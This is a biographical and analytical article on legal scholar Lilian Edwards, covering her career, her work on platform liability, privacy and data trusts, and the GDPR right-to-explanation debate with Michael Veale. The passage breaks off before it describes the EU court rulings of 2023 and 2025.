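# Lilian Edwards: a career from internet law to AI regulation

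## Education, university posts and public roles

Lilian Edwards is a legal scholar based in Scotland who has taught internet law since 1996 and whose recent work is mostly about regulating artificial intelligence. She has held chairs at Southampton, Sheffield, Strathclyde and Newcastle, where she is now an emerita professor. For much of her career she has also advised people outside universities, including a House of Lords committee and the team behind the health service's Covid app.

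Internet law is the law applied to online activity. Much of it applies older areas of law to questions such as who is liable for a libel that a stranger posts on someone else's website, which country's courts can hear a dispute between an online buyer in Leeds and a seller in Lisbon, and what a shop may do with records of its customers' browsing. Data protection law governs the shop's records. It sets rules on how organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people. The main European text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in 2016 and applied from May 2018; the UK kept its own version after Brexit. In Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview* (2025), Edwards described the GDPR as really just a manual of good practice. An organisation should have a reason for collecting data, not reuse it for something else, keep it accurate and not keep it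 forever.

The AI Act is the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Edwards told Solicitors Journal that the Act is very limited, though people often take it to cover all AI. It bans a few uses, including some kinds of facial recognition, and imposes heavy duties at the design stage for a defined list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It also sets some labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes, and its rules for general-purpose AI, such as large language models, began to apply in August 2025. If a company uses software to sort job applications, the GDPR governs what the company does with the applicants' details, while the AI Act adds duties about how the developer builds and checks the software before anyone applies.

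### Expert systems and the Edinburgh years

Edwards's public profiles list no degrees and begin with her first university post, at Strathclyde in Glasgow, from 1986 to 1988. Her Newcastle University staff profile, which gives the fullest list of posts, dates her involvement with law and AI to 1985, a year before that job, but gives no explanation for the date. Her early publications suggest that this involvement was probably with legal expert systems.

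An expert system is a program that holds specialist knowledge and applies it to a user's problem, much as a human expert would. Richard Susskind, then a visiting professor at a law and computing centre at Strathclyde, defined the term roughly this way in a paper based on a 1990 report to the Council of Europe. Usually, a lawyer sets out the rules, a programmer encodes them, and the program questions the user until it has enough facts to apply them. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, a personal look back by a researcher who started out in the 1980s, describes that decade as the idea's high point and the systems as a failure.

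Edwards worked on at least three legal expert systems. With J. A. K. Huntley she wrote "Creating a civil jurisdiction adviser" (1992), about a system for working out which courts can hear a civil case. A 1995 chapter dealt with an adviser on intestate succession, or who inherits when someone dies without a will. In *Prototyping a Legal Decision Support System*, Kingston, Edwards and Hall (2002) described a prototype that offered advice on Scottish divorce law over the web, and used the problems they ran into as guidance for anyone trying the same thing. If "since 1985" refers to this work, it involved a very different kind of AI from the one Edwards writes about now. People typed in the rules of an expert system and could go back and read them. A machine-learning system picks up its patterns from data, so there are no typed-in rules to read, and much of her later work starts from that difficulty.

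She moved to the University of Edinburgh in 1989 and stayed until 2006. In a biography from those years, hosted by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), she lists her interests as IT law, AI and law and "(slightly bizarrely) family law", the field the divorce program covered. Her earlier work had used computers to answer legal questions, but from about 1996, she writes, her main concern became the substantive law on computers and e-commerce. The topics she names are pornography, libel and spam, the liability of internet service providers, cross-border jurisdiction, online privacy and consumer protection.

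At Edinburgh in 1999, Edwards and three colleagues set up SCRIPT, the Scottish Centre for Research into Intellectual Property and Technology, to coordinate work they had been doing separately. Two years later the Arts and Humanities Research Board, a public funder, gave it £850,000 to become a national research centre with a five-year programme. The centre lost its acronym because of the grant, which Edwards regretted in the WIPO biography, but later took it back. As co-director she ran two strands of research, one on how European countries were implementing e-commerce legislation and the other on privacy and free expression online. She also ran the IT law classes, including a master's course that drew 30 to 40 postgraduates a year, mainly from Europe and the Far East.

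In 2006, her last year at Edinburgh, Edwards and Andres Guadamuz organised the first GikII, a workshop on law, technology and popular culture that has met every year since, each time at a different institution. The name is a pun on the Legal Information Institutes, free online libraries of legal materials with names like AustLII and BAILII. Speakers have covered AI, virtual worlds, tattoos and fan fiction. Edwards has a serious argument for including popular culture. Fiction may be bad at predicting technology, she told Solicitors Journal, but it is a good record of what people fear from it. Her example was "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which everything people do changes their public rating, which determines how they can live. When she compares a real proposal to that episode, or to the pre-crime police of *Minority Report*, students and policymakers understand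 the point immediately.

### Southampton, Sheffield, Strathclyde and Newcastle

Edwards held her first chair, in Internet Law, at Southampton from 2006 to 2008. She was then Professor of Internet Law at Sheffield until late 2010, when she returned to Strathclyde. Newcastle University gives her title there as Professor of E-Governance, but a 2014 House of Lords report lists her as Professor of Internet Law. She kept close links with SCRIPT in Edinburgh throughout.

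During her second period at Strathclyde, she was also deputy director of CREATe, the Centre for Creativity, Regulation, Enterprise and Technology. Design Informatics, an Edinburgh group, describes it as a Research Councils UK centre for the study of copyright and business models. In 2014 she and Wiebke Abel wrote a CREATe working paper on whether simple privacy icons and standard contract terms could give consumers more confidence in digital services. She also worked with people who build technology in these years. She joined computing researchers for a 2014 workshop on consent, and she co-wrote "Principles of robotics", a 2017 article on how to regulate robots in the real world, with 13 others.

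In 2018 she left Strathclyde for Newcastle, where she held the chair in Law, Innovation and Society. By then she and the legal scholar Michael Veale had begun their work on automated decisions, which later won a prize. At Newcastle she led the regulation strand of a university-wide research group on data, and held grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the Arts and Humanities Research Council.

Edwards held several outside posts while at Newcastle. She was a partner in Horizon, a digital economy research hub at the University of Nottingham that is part of a programme run by the national funder UK Research and Innovation. She was also the lead on law and AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The profiles do not date either role, but she was a member of the Turing by September 2021. In April 2023 she spoke at the British Library on how to regulate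 foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind modern chatbots, at an event chaired by Adrian Weller, the Turing's head of safe and ethical AI. Queen Mary University of London advertised the event with the question of whether anyone could do better than the EU AI Act.

### Advisory work and evidence to Parliament

Edwards's longest-running outside roles have been with the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group she has advised since 2006, and the Foundation for Information Policy Research, an internet policy think tank whose advisory board she sat on for at least eight years from 2006. She has also consulted for the European Commission, the OECD and WIPO. Her commissions for international bodies include a 2007 briefing for a European Parliament committee, written with Caroline Wilson, on how consumers could get redress when an online purchase from another country went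 wrong, and a study published by WIPO in 2010 on what internet intermediaries should have to do about copyright infringement.

In the summer of 2014 Edwards was specialist adviser to a House of Lords inquiry into abuse on social media. The Select Committee on Communications published its report about six weeks after it was appointed. *Social media and criminal offences* (2014) concluded that the criminal law, nearly all of it older than social media, was generally good enough to prosecute offences such as harassment and threats, so there was no need for a new set of offences. It also concluded that conduct which is legal offline should stay legal online. A specialist adviser helps a committee with the subject but does not sign its conclusions, so the report is weak evidence of her own views.

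In the spring of 2020 NHSX, the health service's digital unit, was developing an app to warn people who had been near someone with Covid. Edwards sat on its ethics board, as Darbyshire noted in *Do We Need a Coronavirus (Safeguards) Act 2020?* (2020). The board was meant to give timely advice on the ethics of the app and make sure people who chose to use it could trust it with their privacy, according to *Ethical preparedness in health research and care*. Edwards evidently thought advice was not enough. She led a group of lawyers in drafting a Coronavirus (Safeguards) Bill, which would have put protections for users into statute. The Biometrics Commissioner cited the bill in a statement on tracing apps, according to *The Coronavirus (Safeguards) Bill 2020* (2020) by ILPC, a London research centre that contributed to the draft.

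The case for legislation depended on how the app worked. NHSX had chosen a centralised design, in which a user with a positive diagnosis could agree to upload a record of recent contacts to a central server, but those contacts had not agreed to this. Removing names also did not make the data anonymous. UK Human Rights Blog's *Digital Contact Tracing Updates from the Human Rights Committee* (2020) gives the example of a user known only as number 5. If the server holds that user's postcode and shows regular contact with one person by day and another at night, someone may be able to work out where the user lives and works, and so identify them.

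In May 2020 Parliament's human rights committee found the government's privacy assurances about its contact-tracing app insufficient and called for legislation, as Edwards had. The committee published its own bill, which provided for a special commissioner who could decide at any point that the app was no longer a proportionate response and should be withdrawn. Parliament never passed such a law, though the UK Human Rights Blog had thought one likely to pass soon. NHSX's trial of the app on the Isle of Wight stopped in June, and NHS Test and Trace launched a redesigned app in September.

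Edwards returned to a Lords committee in September 2021, this time as a witness on police use of new technology. Edwards, McAuley and colleagues (2021) used live facial recognition as their main example in *Response to Call for Evidence*. South Wales Police had tried it at about 50 large public events, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the trial unlawful, largely because the force had not shown that the system was free of unacceptable racial and sex bias. The four academics wanted police forces to carry out an impact assessment (a documented study of the harm a system may do) before using such technology, to publish the assessment, and to consult the public in earnest. They also wanted trials that compared a new system with existing practice, because hype and tight budgets could otherwise drive the decision.

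Edwards and colleagues directed some of their sharpest criticism at the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK. The office had found no basis for action over police facial recognition, relying on a High Court ruling that the Welsh trial was lawful. When the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling, the office took no further action. Edwards and colleagues asked the committee to find out whether this was due to a lack of money or political hesitancy. Edwards was still making the complaint four years later, when she told Solicitors Journal that the GDPR's rules were reasonably fine but governments lacked the will to enforce them.

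In September 2021, Edwards began a part-time secondment as Expert Legal Adviser to the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body whose stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. She was appointed to lead its work on the AI Act, then still a proposal. She had already written a briefing on the proposal for the institute, and followed it with a longer paper in 2022.

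### Position in December 2026

Edwards is Emerita Professor of Law, Innovation and Society at Newcastle, a title she held by October 2025. The University of Glasgow's *Professor Lilian Edwards* page lists her as an honorary professor in its law school. She is also a visiting scholar at Edinburgh, 20 years after leaving her post there, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Book Launch* notice. The launch, set for 10 December, is for the second edition of *Law, Policy and the Internet*, a textbook she edited with Catalina Goanta and Lachlan Urquhart, one of her co-authors on the police evidence. She is also director of a company, Pangloss Consulting Ltd, a role Solicitors Journal lists alongside her emerita title.

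Many online biographies of Edwards are out of date. Internet Policy Review's *Lilian Edwards* page still lists her as holding a chair at Newcastle. Technology and Regulation's *New editorial board member* (2025), which welcomed her to the journal that January, reprints an older biography that ends with her move to Newcastle in 2018.

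## Platform liability, online privacy and the textbooks

Much of Edwards's work on internet law concerns the liability of online platforms and the privacy of their users. For years these were separate fields with separate laws. They began to overlap when platforms started using what they knew about people to decide what each user would see.

### The E-Commerce Directive and a defamatory post

Intermediary liability rules determine when a company is legally responsible for other people's content that it carries or hosts. In the 1990s, courts had to develop these rules by analogy. In 1991, a New York court compared CompuServe, an early internet provider, to a distributor of other people's publications. Four years later, another New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, with full liability, because Prodigy had made some editorial decisions. A provider could therefore face more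 liability for moderating its forums than for leaving them alone.

*Role and Responsibility of Internet Intermediaries in the Field of Copyright*, by Edwards, sets out the providers' case for a special immunity. Providers argued that they could not check everything that passed through their servers. BT estimated in 1999 that monitoring newsgroups alone would take 1,500 new staff working round the clock. Providers also thought it unfair to punish them for carrying other people's messages, and they warned that full liability might drive a young industry out of Europe. Governments wanted pornography and libel removed, and only the providers were able to do it. According to *Policies for Intermediary Immunity* (2009), an article from the UK's Society for Computers and Law, the two sides agreed that providers would "do something" about pornography and in return would not be liable as publishers.

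The EU's version of the deal was the E-Commerce Directive of June 2000, which set different rules for different types of service. A "mere conduit", such as a broadband company, only transmits content and had almost no liability for it. A host, which stores content for its users, was protected from prosecution if it had no actual knowledge of the illegal content. To be protected from a claim for damages, it also had to be unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knew, it stayed protected only if it removed or blocked the content "expeditiously". National governments could not impose a general duty on hosts to look for illegal material, though a court could still order a host to end a particular infringement.

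Suppose someone falsely claims on a community forum that a named plumber steals from customers. The author is liable for libel, but the broadband company that carried the post is not. Open Rights Group's *Intermediary liability* cites the English case of *Bunt v Tilley* for the rule protecting the company. The plumber has no claim against the forum's owner at this stage either, because the owner has not read the post and has no duty to search for it.

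The plumber then emails the owner a link to the post and explains why it is false. The owner now probably has knowledge and must act "expeditiously", which the Directive did not define. It was therefore unclear whether the owner had time to check the facts or find a lawyer. UK regulations set a two-day limit for terrorist material but none for libel. The owner stays protected from liability by deleting the post promptly. An owner who leaves it up loses that protection, and the plumber can sue under ordinary libel law, where the owner may have to prove that a stranger's accusation is true.

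Most owners would delete the post, and they would probably do the same if the accusation were true. The Directive did not require a host to tell the author about a complaint or to restore what it removed. Edwards's study describes several tests of how hosts respond to complaints. Researchers at Oxford asked a major UK provider to remove a web page as a pirate copy. The page was an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, and the provider removed it without objecting. A Dutch campaigner ran a similar test on ten providers, and seven took the text down.

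American copyright law has more safeguards. The host must tell the author about a removal, and the author can have the material restored unless the complainant goes to court. Even so, two researchers who examined 876 takedown notices sent to Google between 2002 and 2005 found that 30% raised obvious questions about validity. All this evidence concerns copyright, but libel complaints are probably at least as effective at getting material removed. A host can often settle a copyright complaint by looking up a date, but it can't easily find out whether a plumber steals.

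### From benevolent hosts to platforms that rank

In April 2005 Edwards gave a keynote on this subject at a WIPO seminar in Geneva. According to *WIPO seminar on ISP liability* (2005), a report by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, she presented the Directive as a compromise whose categories were already under strain, since "service provider" by then included auction sites, search engines, blogs and price comparison sites. She also disputed a film industry representative's claim that nobody could compete with free, pointing out that people buy mineral water.

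The titles of her textbook chapters roughly show how her emphasis changed. The 2005 chapter was "The Problem of Intermediary Service Provider Liability", the 2009 chapter was "The Fall and Rise of Intermediary Liability Online", and the 2018 chapter was "'With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility?': The Rise of Platform Liability".

The WIPO study came between the last two. Her publication list dates it to 2010, but WIPO released it in June 2011, as Edwards announced in *My report for WIPO on filesharing and intermediaries* (2011). She writes that the early immunity rules were written with hosts in mind such as a university storing its students' files, and it was easy to see such a host as innocent. YouTube was harder to see that way because it sold advertising beside whatever its users uploaded, so its income depended on how popular that material was, including the clips that infringed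 copyright.

The media company Viacom sued YouTube's owner, Google, for a billion dollars on roughly this argument, and lost at first instance in 2010. The judge held that YouTube had to know about specific clips, and that a general awareness of widespread infringement was not enough. An appeal court later reopened the case, and the companies settled. The European Court of Justice took a different approach in a case about Google's search advertising, holding that a host kept its immunity only while its role was "merely technical, automatic and passive".

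Edwards still thought notice and takedown a fair and practicable balance in 2011. She worried most that rights holders would push platforms into filtering everything in advance, which would harm free speech and privacy. A few weeks after the study came out, the Court of Justice came close to addressing ranking when it ruled in L'Oréal v eBay that a marketplace could lose its immunity by promoting particular listings or improving how they were presented.

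In the 2025 interview with Solicitors Journal, Edwards said platforms had once seemed benevolent middlemen who gave people free services, and the law sympathised with them when users posted something bad. She now called them "non-neutral, profit-maximising, opaque, global powers". She put the change down to their spread into news, search and AI tools, the concentration of the market in four or five companies, and algorithms that decide what people see and favour outrage because it sells advertising. She said public perception began to change in 2003–2005. Her own study, several years later, still dealt more with platforms having to police too much than with their power over users.

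Ranking also affects the plumber. On the old forum, the accusation sat in a thread, newest post first, and perhaps 50 people read it. On a large platform, software predicts what will keep each user reading, detects the angry replies under the post and shows the post to 200,000 people. Most of the harm now comes from how the platform distributes the post, though nobody at the company has read it. Deleting the post after a complaint does not change the ranking software. Much of what worries people about their feeds, such as a long run of lawful dieting videos shown to an anxious teenager, would never justify a complaint. To address that, a regulator has to ask what the software maximises, what data about each user goes into it and who checks the results, and it would ask much the same about software that sorts job applicants.

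A platform could reply that every feed needs some order, and that ranking is as automatic as storage. If it were liable for everything it ranked, it would delete far more than it does now, and the Oxford and Dutch tests suggest this danger is real. This is a good reason to keep the shield for individual posts, but a weak argument against regulating the ranking system itself. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which replaced the Directive's liability rules, keeps the shield and adds separate duties for the largest platforms.

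### A trust for personal data

Edwards's work on privacy began with junk email. In *Canning the Spam and Cutting the Cookies*, Edwards reported that spam had grown from 7% of global email in April 2001 to at least half of EU email in January 2004. Each message cost the sender less than 0.025 cents, while recipients bore nearly all the burden in bandwidth, time and irritation. Cookies, the small files that websites leave on a visitor's computer to record what the visitor does, raised a similar problem, except that most people had never heard of them.

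Edwards thought data protection law was a poor answer to spam. It was meant to get responsible businesses to follow administrative rules, and spammers were not responsible businesses. The usual maximum fine in the UK was £5,000, prosecutions were rare, and an estimated 90% of the spam in Europe came from elsewhere. The law also protected only living individuals, so it did little for small companies, which suffered from spam at least as much as individuals did.

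Suing was also impractical when each person's loss was small. If a company's tracking does a penny's worth of harm to each of ten million people, the total is £100,000, but nobody goes to court over a penny, so the company pays nothing. Edwards was still making this point in 2025, when she asked what the damages would be for three spam emails.

In a short conference paper, Edwards (2003) proposed borrowing a solution from the law of trusts. In a trust, a truster hands property to a trustee, who controls it but must use it for the benefit of a beneficiary. For example, a parent might leave money with a solicitor for a child. The truster can also be the beneficiary. In Edwards's analogy, an online shopper is both truster and beneficiary, and the shop that collects the shopper's data is the trustee.

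In the full article, "Reconstructing consumer privacy protection on-line: a modest proposal" (2004), Edwards combined this comparison with an alternative payment scheme that William Fisher of Harvard had devised for copyright holders in the age of free downloads. Her equivalent was a "privacy tax" on the profits of companies that collect and process data. The money would compensate people for identified privacy harms without requiring them to prove fault. It would also pay for better enforcement and for software to help people protect themselves. In exchange, companies would face less data protection bureaucracy.

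The scheme would compensate people for losses too small to justify suing. It is less effective at stopping the conduct, because a company that has paid the tax may feel entitled to carry on, and a spammer in another country with no declared profits would pay nothing. It would also give people no say in how companies used their data.

The work won the first Barbara Wellbery Memorial Award, a $3,000 international prize for writing on privacy. Wellbery, a US lawyer who died in 2003, negotiated the "safe harbor" privacy agreement between the US and the EU. Edwards received the award in Poland in 2004, at the annual conference of data protection commissioners, according to Burk (2005), in *Call for papers for Barbara Wellbery Memorial Award in privacy*.

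### Whether Edwards invented data trusts

In a data trust, a trustee manages many people's data, or their rights over it, on their behalf. According to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile*, Edwards "invented the notion of data trusts" in her prize-winning work, and EU legislation adopted the idea ten years later.

Her 2003 paper came 11 years before Wittes and Bennett (2014) made a trusteeship proposal in the US, in *Databuse and a Trusteeship Model of Consumer Protection*, and 14 years before a review for the British government recommended data trusts for sharing data for AI. But the term has come to mean something different from her 2004 scheme. In the British review it meant an agreed set of relationships, and explicitly not a legal entity. Legal scholars then proposed actual trusts, in which people would pool their rights under the GDPR and an independent trustee would bargain with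 companies for the whole group. Anyone unhappy with one trust could move to another. Edwards had compared the law of trusts with the relationship between a customer and the company collecting the data, and had relied on a tax to make the company pay. She can fairly be credited with an early version of the idea, but other people later proposed the independent trustee who bargains for a group.

The statement about EU legislation is less accurate. The European Commission proposed the Data Governance Act in 2020, 16 years after the article, and the EU adopted it in 2022. Edwards told Solicitors Journal that the Act gave a legal structure to "data altruism", in which people donate their data, often medical data, to projects that benefit society. She thought this was a reasonable idea, but her original idea had been collective redress for small harms. She had also seen very little evidence that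 data altruism had produced transformative projects.

Other scholars had doubts about the trust itself. *Data trusts more data than trust* (2019) tested the proposals against English trust law and considered class actions as a way to give people some collective power after a data breach. Van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022), in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, questioned the wider move towards trust-based institutions as an alternative or addition to control over data. A recurring difficulty is that a trust normally holds property, and lawyers disagree about whether data is property. Supporters answer that the trustee can hold people's legal rights over the data, which avoids the question.

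By 2025 Edwards had given up on data trusts as a legal form. She told the journal that they were hard to explain, hard to set up in law, and tied to the argument about property. She still believed that people should be able to use data rights together, and gave the example of a group of Uber drivers organised by James Farrar and Worker Info Exchange. Uber was not open about how it calculated their pay, so the drivers used apps to record their own trips and could use those records to bargain collectively.

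The example is a good one for workers, but it does not address the original problem. The drivers had strong reason to organise because they faced a single company and their livelihoods were at stake. Ten million people who have each lost a penny to a tracking company do not know one another and have little reason to put time into organising. Collective bargaining is unlikely to help them, though they are the people the 2004 tax was meant for.

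Edwards has also written about privacy after death, publishing "Protecting Post-Mortem Privacy", an article on the privacy interests of the dead in a digital world, with Edina Harbinja in 2013. Data protection law is of little help because it covers only the living, a limit the GDPR kept. If a family asks an email company for a dead daughter's messages, she cannot object, and friends whose emails are in her account may not know about the request. Someone has to decide whether her right to privacy ended when she died, passed to her heirs or still binds the company.

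### The textbooks from 1997 to 2026

Edwards has edited or co-edited a general book on internet law about every six years since 1997, always for Hart Publishing. Charlotte Waelde, an intellectual property specialist and Edinburgh colleague, co-edited the three editions of *Law and the Internet* with her.

| Year | Book | Editors | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | *Law and the Internet* | Edwards, Waelde | Essays, including one by Edwards on defamation |
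| 2000 | *Law and the Internet*, second edition | Edwards, Waelde | E-commerce, intellectual property and content liability |
| 2005 | *The New Legal Framework for E-Commerce in Europe* | Edwards | The E-Commerce Directive and related laws, including spam and cookies |
| 2009 | *Law and the Internet*, third edition | Edwards, Waelde | Nine chapters on intellectual property, eight on privacy, data protection and cybercrime, four on e-commerce |
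| 2018 | *Law, Policy and the Internet* | Edwards | Six of 13 chapters on privacy, data protection and surveillance |
| 2026 | *Law, Policy and the Internet*, second edition | Edwards, Goanta, Urquhart | AI, platforms, privacy, online safety, gig work and competition |

The 2026 book is the second edition of *Law, Policy and the Internet*, but the fifth book overall, counting the three earlier editions of *Law and the Internet*. Edwards introduced the new title in 2018 and restarted the edition numbering. Some catalogues date the 2018 volume to 2019, the year on its copyright page.

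The biggest change in subject matter between 2009 and 2018 was the loss of intellectual property, which had nine chapters in 2009 but is not mentioned in any chapter title in Edwards (2018), *Law, policy and the internet*. This may be partly because Waelde was no longer co-editor, though privacy law had also grown a great deal in those years. AI barely appears in the 2018 contents. Only one chapter title mentions machine learning, that of Edwards's data protection chapter, subtitled "From Spam and Cookies to Big Data, Machine Learning and Profiling". She had been writing about spam and cookies since the early 2000s, and the textbook added machine learning to those existing topics.

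Edwards edited the 2026 edition of *Law, Policy and the Internet* (Hart Publishing) with Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University and Lachlan Urquhart of Edinburgh, who works on technology law and how people interact with computers. The advance contents list 15 chapters, four of them with AI in the title. Reuben Binns of Oxford explains the technology to lawyers before the chapters on law, and Andres Guadamuz covers copyright in a chapter on AI. The final contents may differ a little, since Edinburgh Law School gives the number of chapters as 14 and mentions a contributor from Glasgow who is not in the advance list.

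Goanta wrote the chapter on platform regulation, which covers the law from the E-Commerce Directive to the DSA. Edwards had written that chapter in 2005, 2009 and 2018. This time she kept the chapter on privacy and data protection and wrote a new one with Urquhart on AI regulation.

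## The right to an explanation and the work with Michael Veale

In 2017 Edwards began publishing with Michael Veale, then a doctoral candidate at University College London who worked on machine learning and public policy. Their first article responded to a short paper that Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had written for a machine-learning workshop in 2016. Goodman and Flaxman had claimed that the GDPR would give people a "right to an explanation" of decisions made by algorithms, which surprised some data protection lawyers and was widely reported in the press. *Slave to the Algorithm?* argued that the law was much less clear than that, and that such a right would probably disappoint people even if it existed.

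Edwards and Veale described the work as a sometimes heated collaboration between a data protection lawyer and a machine-learning specialist. It won a best-paper award in 2019 from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. They had already restated the argument for computer security specialists in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018).

### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

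That list does not include an explanation, which appears only in Recital 71. Recitals are introductory notes that help courts interpret a law's articles, and they don't normally create rights by themselves. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that EU legislators had left the right out of Article 22 on purpose, since it had appeared in earlier drafts. Edwards and Veale also thought the recital was a weak basis for the right. They found it odd that people would get an explanation only where they had lost the main right, for example by consenting to the automated decision.

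Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR was a better candidate for a right to an explanation. It lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and "envisaged consequences". A similar right had existed in EU law since 1995, but hardly anyone had used it. Wachter and her co-authors read "envisaged" as referring to the future, so that an organisation would owe only a general description of its system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued instead that the information had to be good enough for people to exercise their rights, and that this was a right to an explanation whether or not the GDPR used the phrase. Edwards and Veale were closer to Selbst and Powles. They thought Article 15 could cover an explanation given after a decision, and perhaps some decisions in which a human took part.

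The disagreement matters because explaining a model is different from explaining one person's result. A bank explaining its lending model might describe the data it used for training, how it tested the model and how often the model is wrong. If it explains one refusal, it tells the applicant which facts counted against her, what change would have reversed the result, or how the model treated people like her. Edwards and Veale expected explanations of single results to be more useful to the person affected. They are also easier to produce, because even a complex model may behave simply across cases close to a given one.

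In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) developed this kind of explanation into a proposal. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The lender doesn't have to reveal how its model works, and the applicant learns something she can act on. They still held that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but wanted organisations to give one after every automated decision.

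### The case against relying on explanations

Edwards and Veale first argued that the right would cover few decisions. Software that seriously affects people's lives usually advises a human, so the decision isn't "solely" automated. In 2016, for example, ProPublica reported that criminal risk scores used in American courts were racially biased, but the courts officially treated those scores as advice. The decision must also have a significant effect, which excludes other cases. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had found that searches for names associated with black people brought up more adverts suggesting an arrest record, 25% more on one website. This is plainly bad for black people as a group, but it is hard to show that one advert, which nobody has to click, significantly affects one person. Companies could also cite trade secrets to avoid explaining a decision.

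France had already drafted a broader right for decisions by public bodies. Under a law of 2016 and a decree of March 2017, a public body that uses an algorithm in a decision about someone must, on request, explain how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from. It must also disclose the algorithm's operations and the settings applied to that person, with their weights where appropriate. The right covers software that only advises an official, and it requires an explanation of the individual result. Edwards and Veale thought it a real advance on the GDPR. But it does not apply to private companies, which do far more profiling, and it exempts areas such as defence. Weights are also of little use if people cannot understand the inputs.

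Even where a right applies, people have to exercise it themselves. Few people make even an ordinary request for the data an organisation holds on them, and those who use such requests effectively are mostly journalists, or insiders who know how the company stores its records. Someone who gets an explanation and wants to challenge the decision then needs time, expertise and often a lawyer, with little legal aid and, in much of Europe, no class action to join. Edwards and Veale compared this to online consent, where people tick a box to accept a privacy policy they haven't read and couldn't negotiate, and their consent mostly protects the company.

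The explanation may also be hard to understand. LinkedIn claimed to hold over 100,000 variables on each user, and many such variables record things like how long someone takes to click. Edwards and Veale also worried that the people who ask for explanations may get inaccurate ones. The system has probably treated these people strangely, often because their data is unusual, and a simplified account of a model tends to be least accurate for unusual cases. Edwards and Veale had no empirical research to show that this happens.

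*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the general difficulty. The researchers showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, collected nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six of the experts, who found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. It's a very small study, but ordinary borrowers are unlikely to do better than legal experts. Wachter's income example is much easier to follow, so only some explanations seem to have this problem.

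A clear and accurate explanation can still fail to reveal discrimination. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a hiring tool, which accepts 200 of the men and 100 of the women. The tool marks people down for gaps in employment, which more of the women have because they took time off to look after children. Every rejected applicant gets a letter accurately explaining the decision. One woman learns that she would have got an interview without her 14-month gap. A man with the same record gets the same letter. Neither can tell that the tool accepts men at twice the rate of women.

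Comparing letters would hardly help the rejected applicants. If all 1,700 found one another, they would count 800 men and 900 women, which looks fairly even. They could easily find the difference in acceptance rates if they knew how many men and women applied and how many of each got through, but the employer has those figures. The difference alone doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify the rule, but it gives a regulator reason to ask whether employment gaps predict anything about the work. An explanation of the whole model could include acceptance rates by sex, though the GDPR does not clearly entitle an applicant to them.

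Edwards and Veale called the danger a "transparency fallacy", the illusion that an explanation is a remedy. The woman in the example has her letter but still no interview, and the employer can cite 1,700 letters as evidence that it treats applicants properly.

Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, reviewed the 2017 article for Jotwell in August 2018. She recommended it strongly but objected to its "almost offhand dismissal" of transparency for individuals. She argued that explaining a decision to someone respects their dignity and helps make the decision legitimate. She was also surprised that Edwards and Veale had not discussed the right to correct wrong data. The hiring example supports her on this. If the software misread a date and the 14-month gap never existed, the letter lets the applicant find the mistake, while a table of acceptance rates would not. Explanations are good at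 exposing errors in one person's case but not patterns across many people. Edwards and Veale accepted in 2018 that individual rights deserve a firm place among the remedies, a milder position than the title of their first article suggests.

### Checking systems before they cause harm

Edwards and Veale preferred to stop bad systems from reaching people, and thought the GDPR already had some tools for this. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation has not reduced, the organisation must consult the regulator, which can ban the system. The employer in the example could run the tool on 2,000 past applications, find the gap and fix it before rejecting anyone.

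Article 25, on data protection by design, requires organisations to build safeguards into a system as they develop it, such as collecting only the data they need. Article 42 encourages voluntary certification. An independent body could certify the software, how it performs or the people who use it, with different standards for hiring, housing and policing.

These tools have their own weaknesses, and Edwards and Veale discussed most of them. An organisation doesn't have to publish its impact assessment, and the EU moved an explicit reference to discrimination from the main text to the recitals. Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, so they have little reason to punish them. TrustE, a privacy seal that many American companies used to show they met European standards, had a long record of overlooking members' breaches. Kaminski's strongest objection, that companies may capture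 the whole arrangement unless there is some public transparency, applies here. An unpublished assessment that nobody checks could create much the same illusion as an unhelpful explanation.

Edwards and Veale therefore also wanted organisations to act for users, a collective remedy like the one Edwards had earlier sought in data trusts. Article 80 lets people appoint a non-profit body to complain or sue for them. It also allows each country to let such bodies bring cases without waiting for a victim to come forward, but the UK government declined this option. That option would matter a great deal in the hiring example, because none of the victims knows about the gap. The body would still need the employer's data, and Edwards and Veale suggested secure sites where outsiders could examine models and records without making them public.

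### The rulings of 2023 and 2025

For years no court settled whether the right existed. Edwards was still asking in July 2020, in slides titled *A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making?* Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer found no case law on it in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023). The EU Court of Justice then ruled twice on credit scores.

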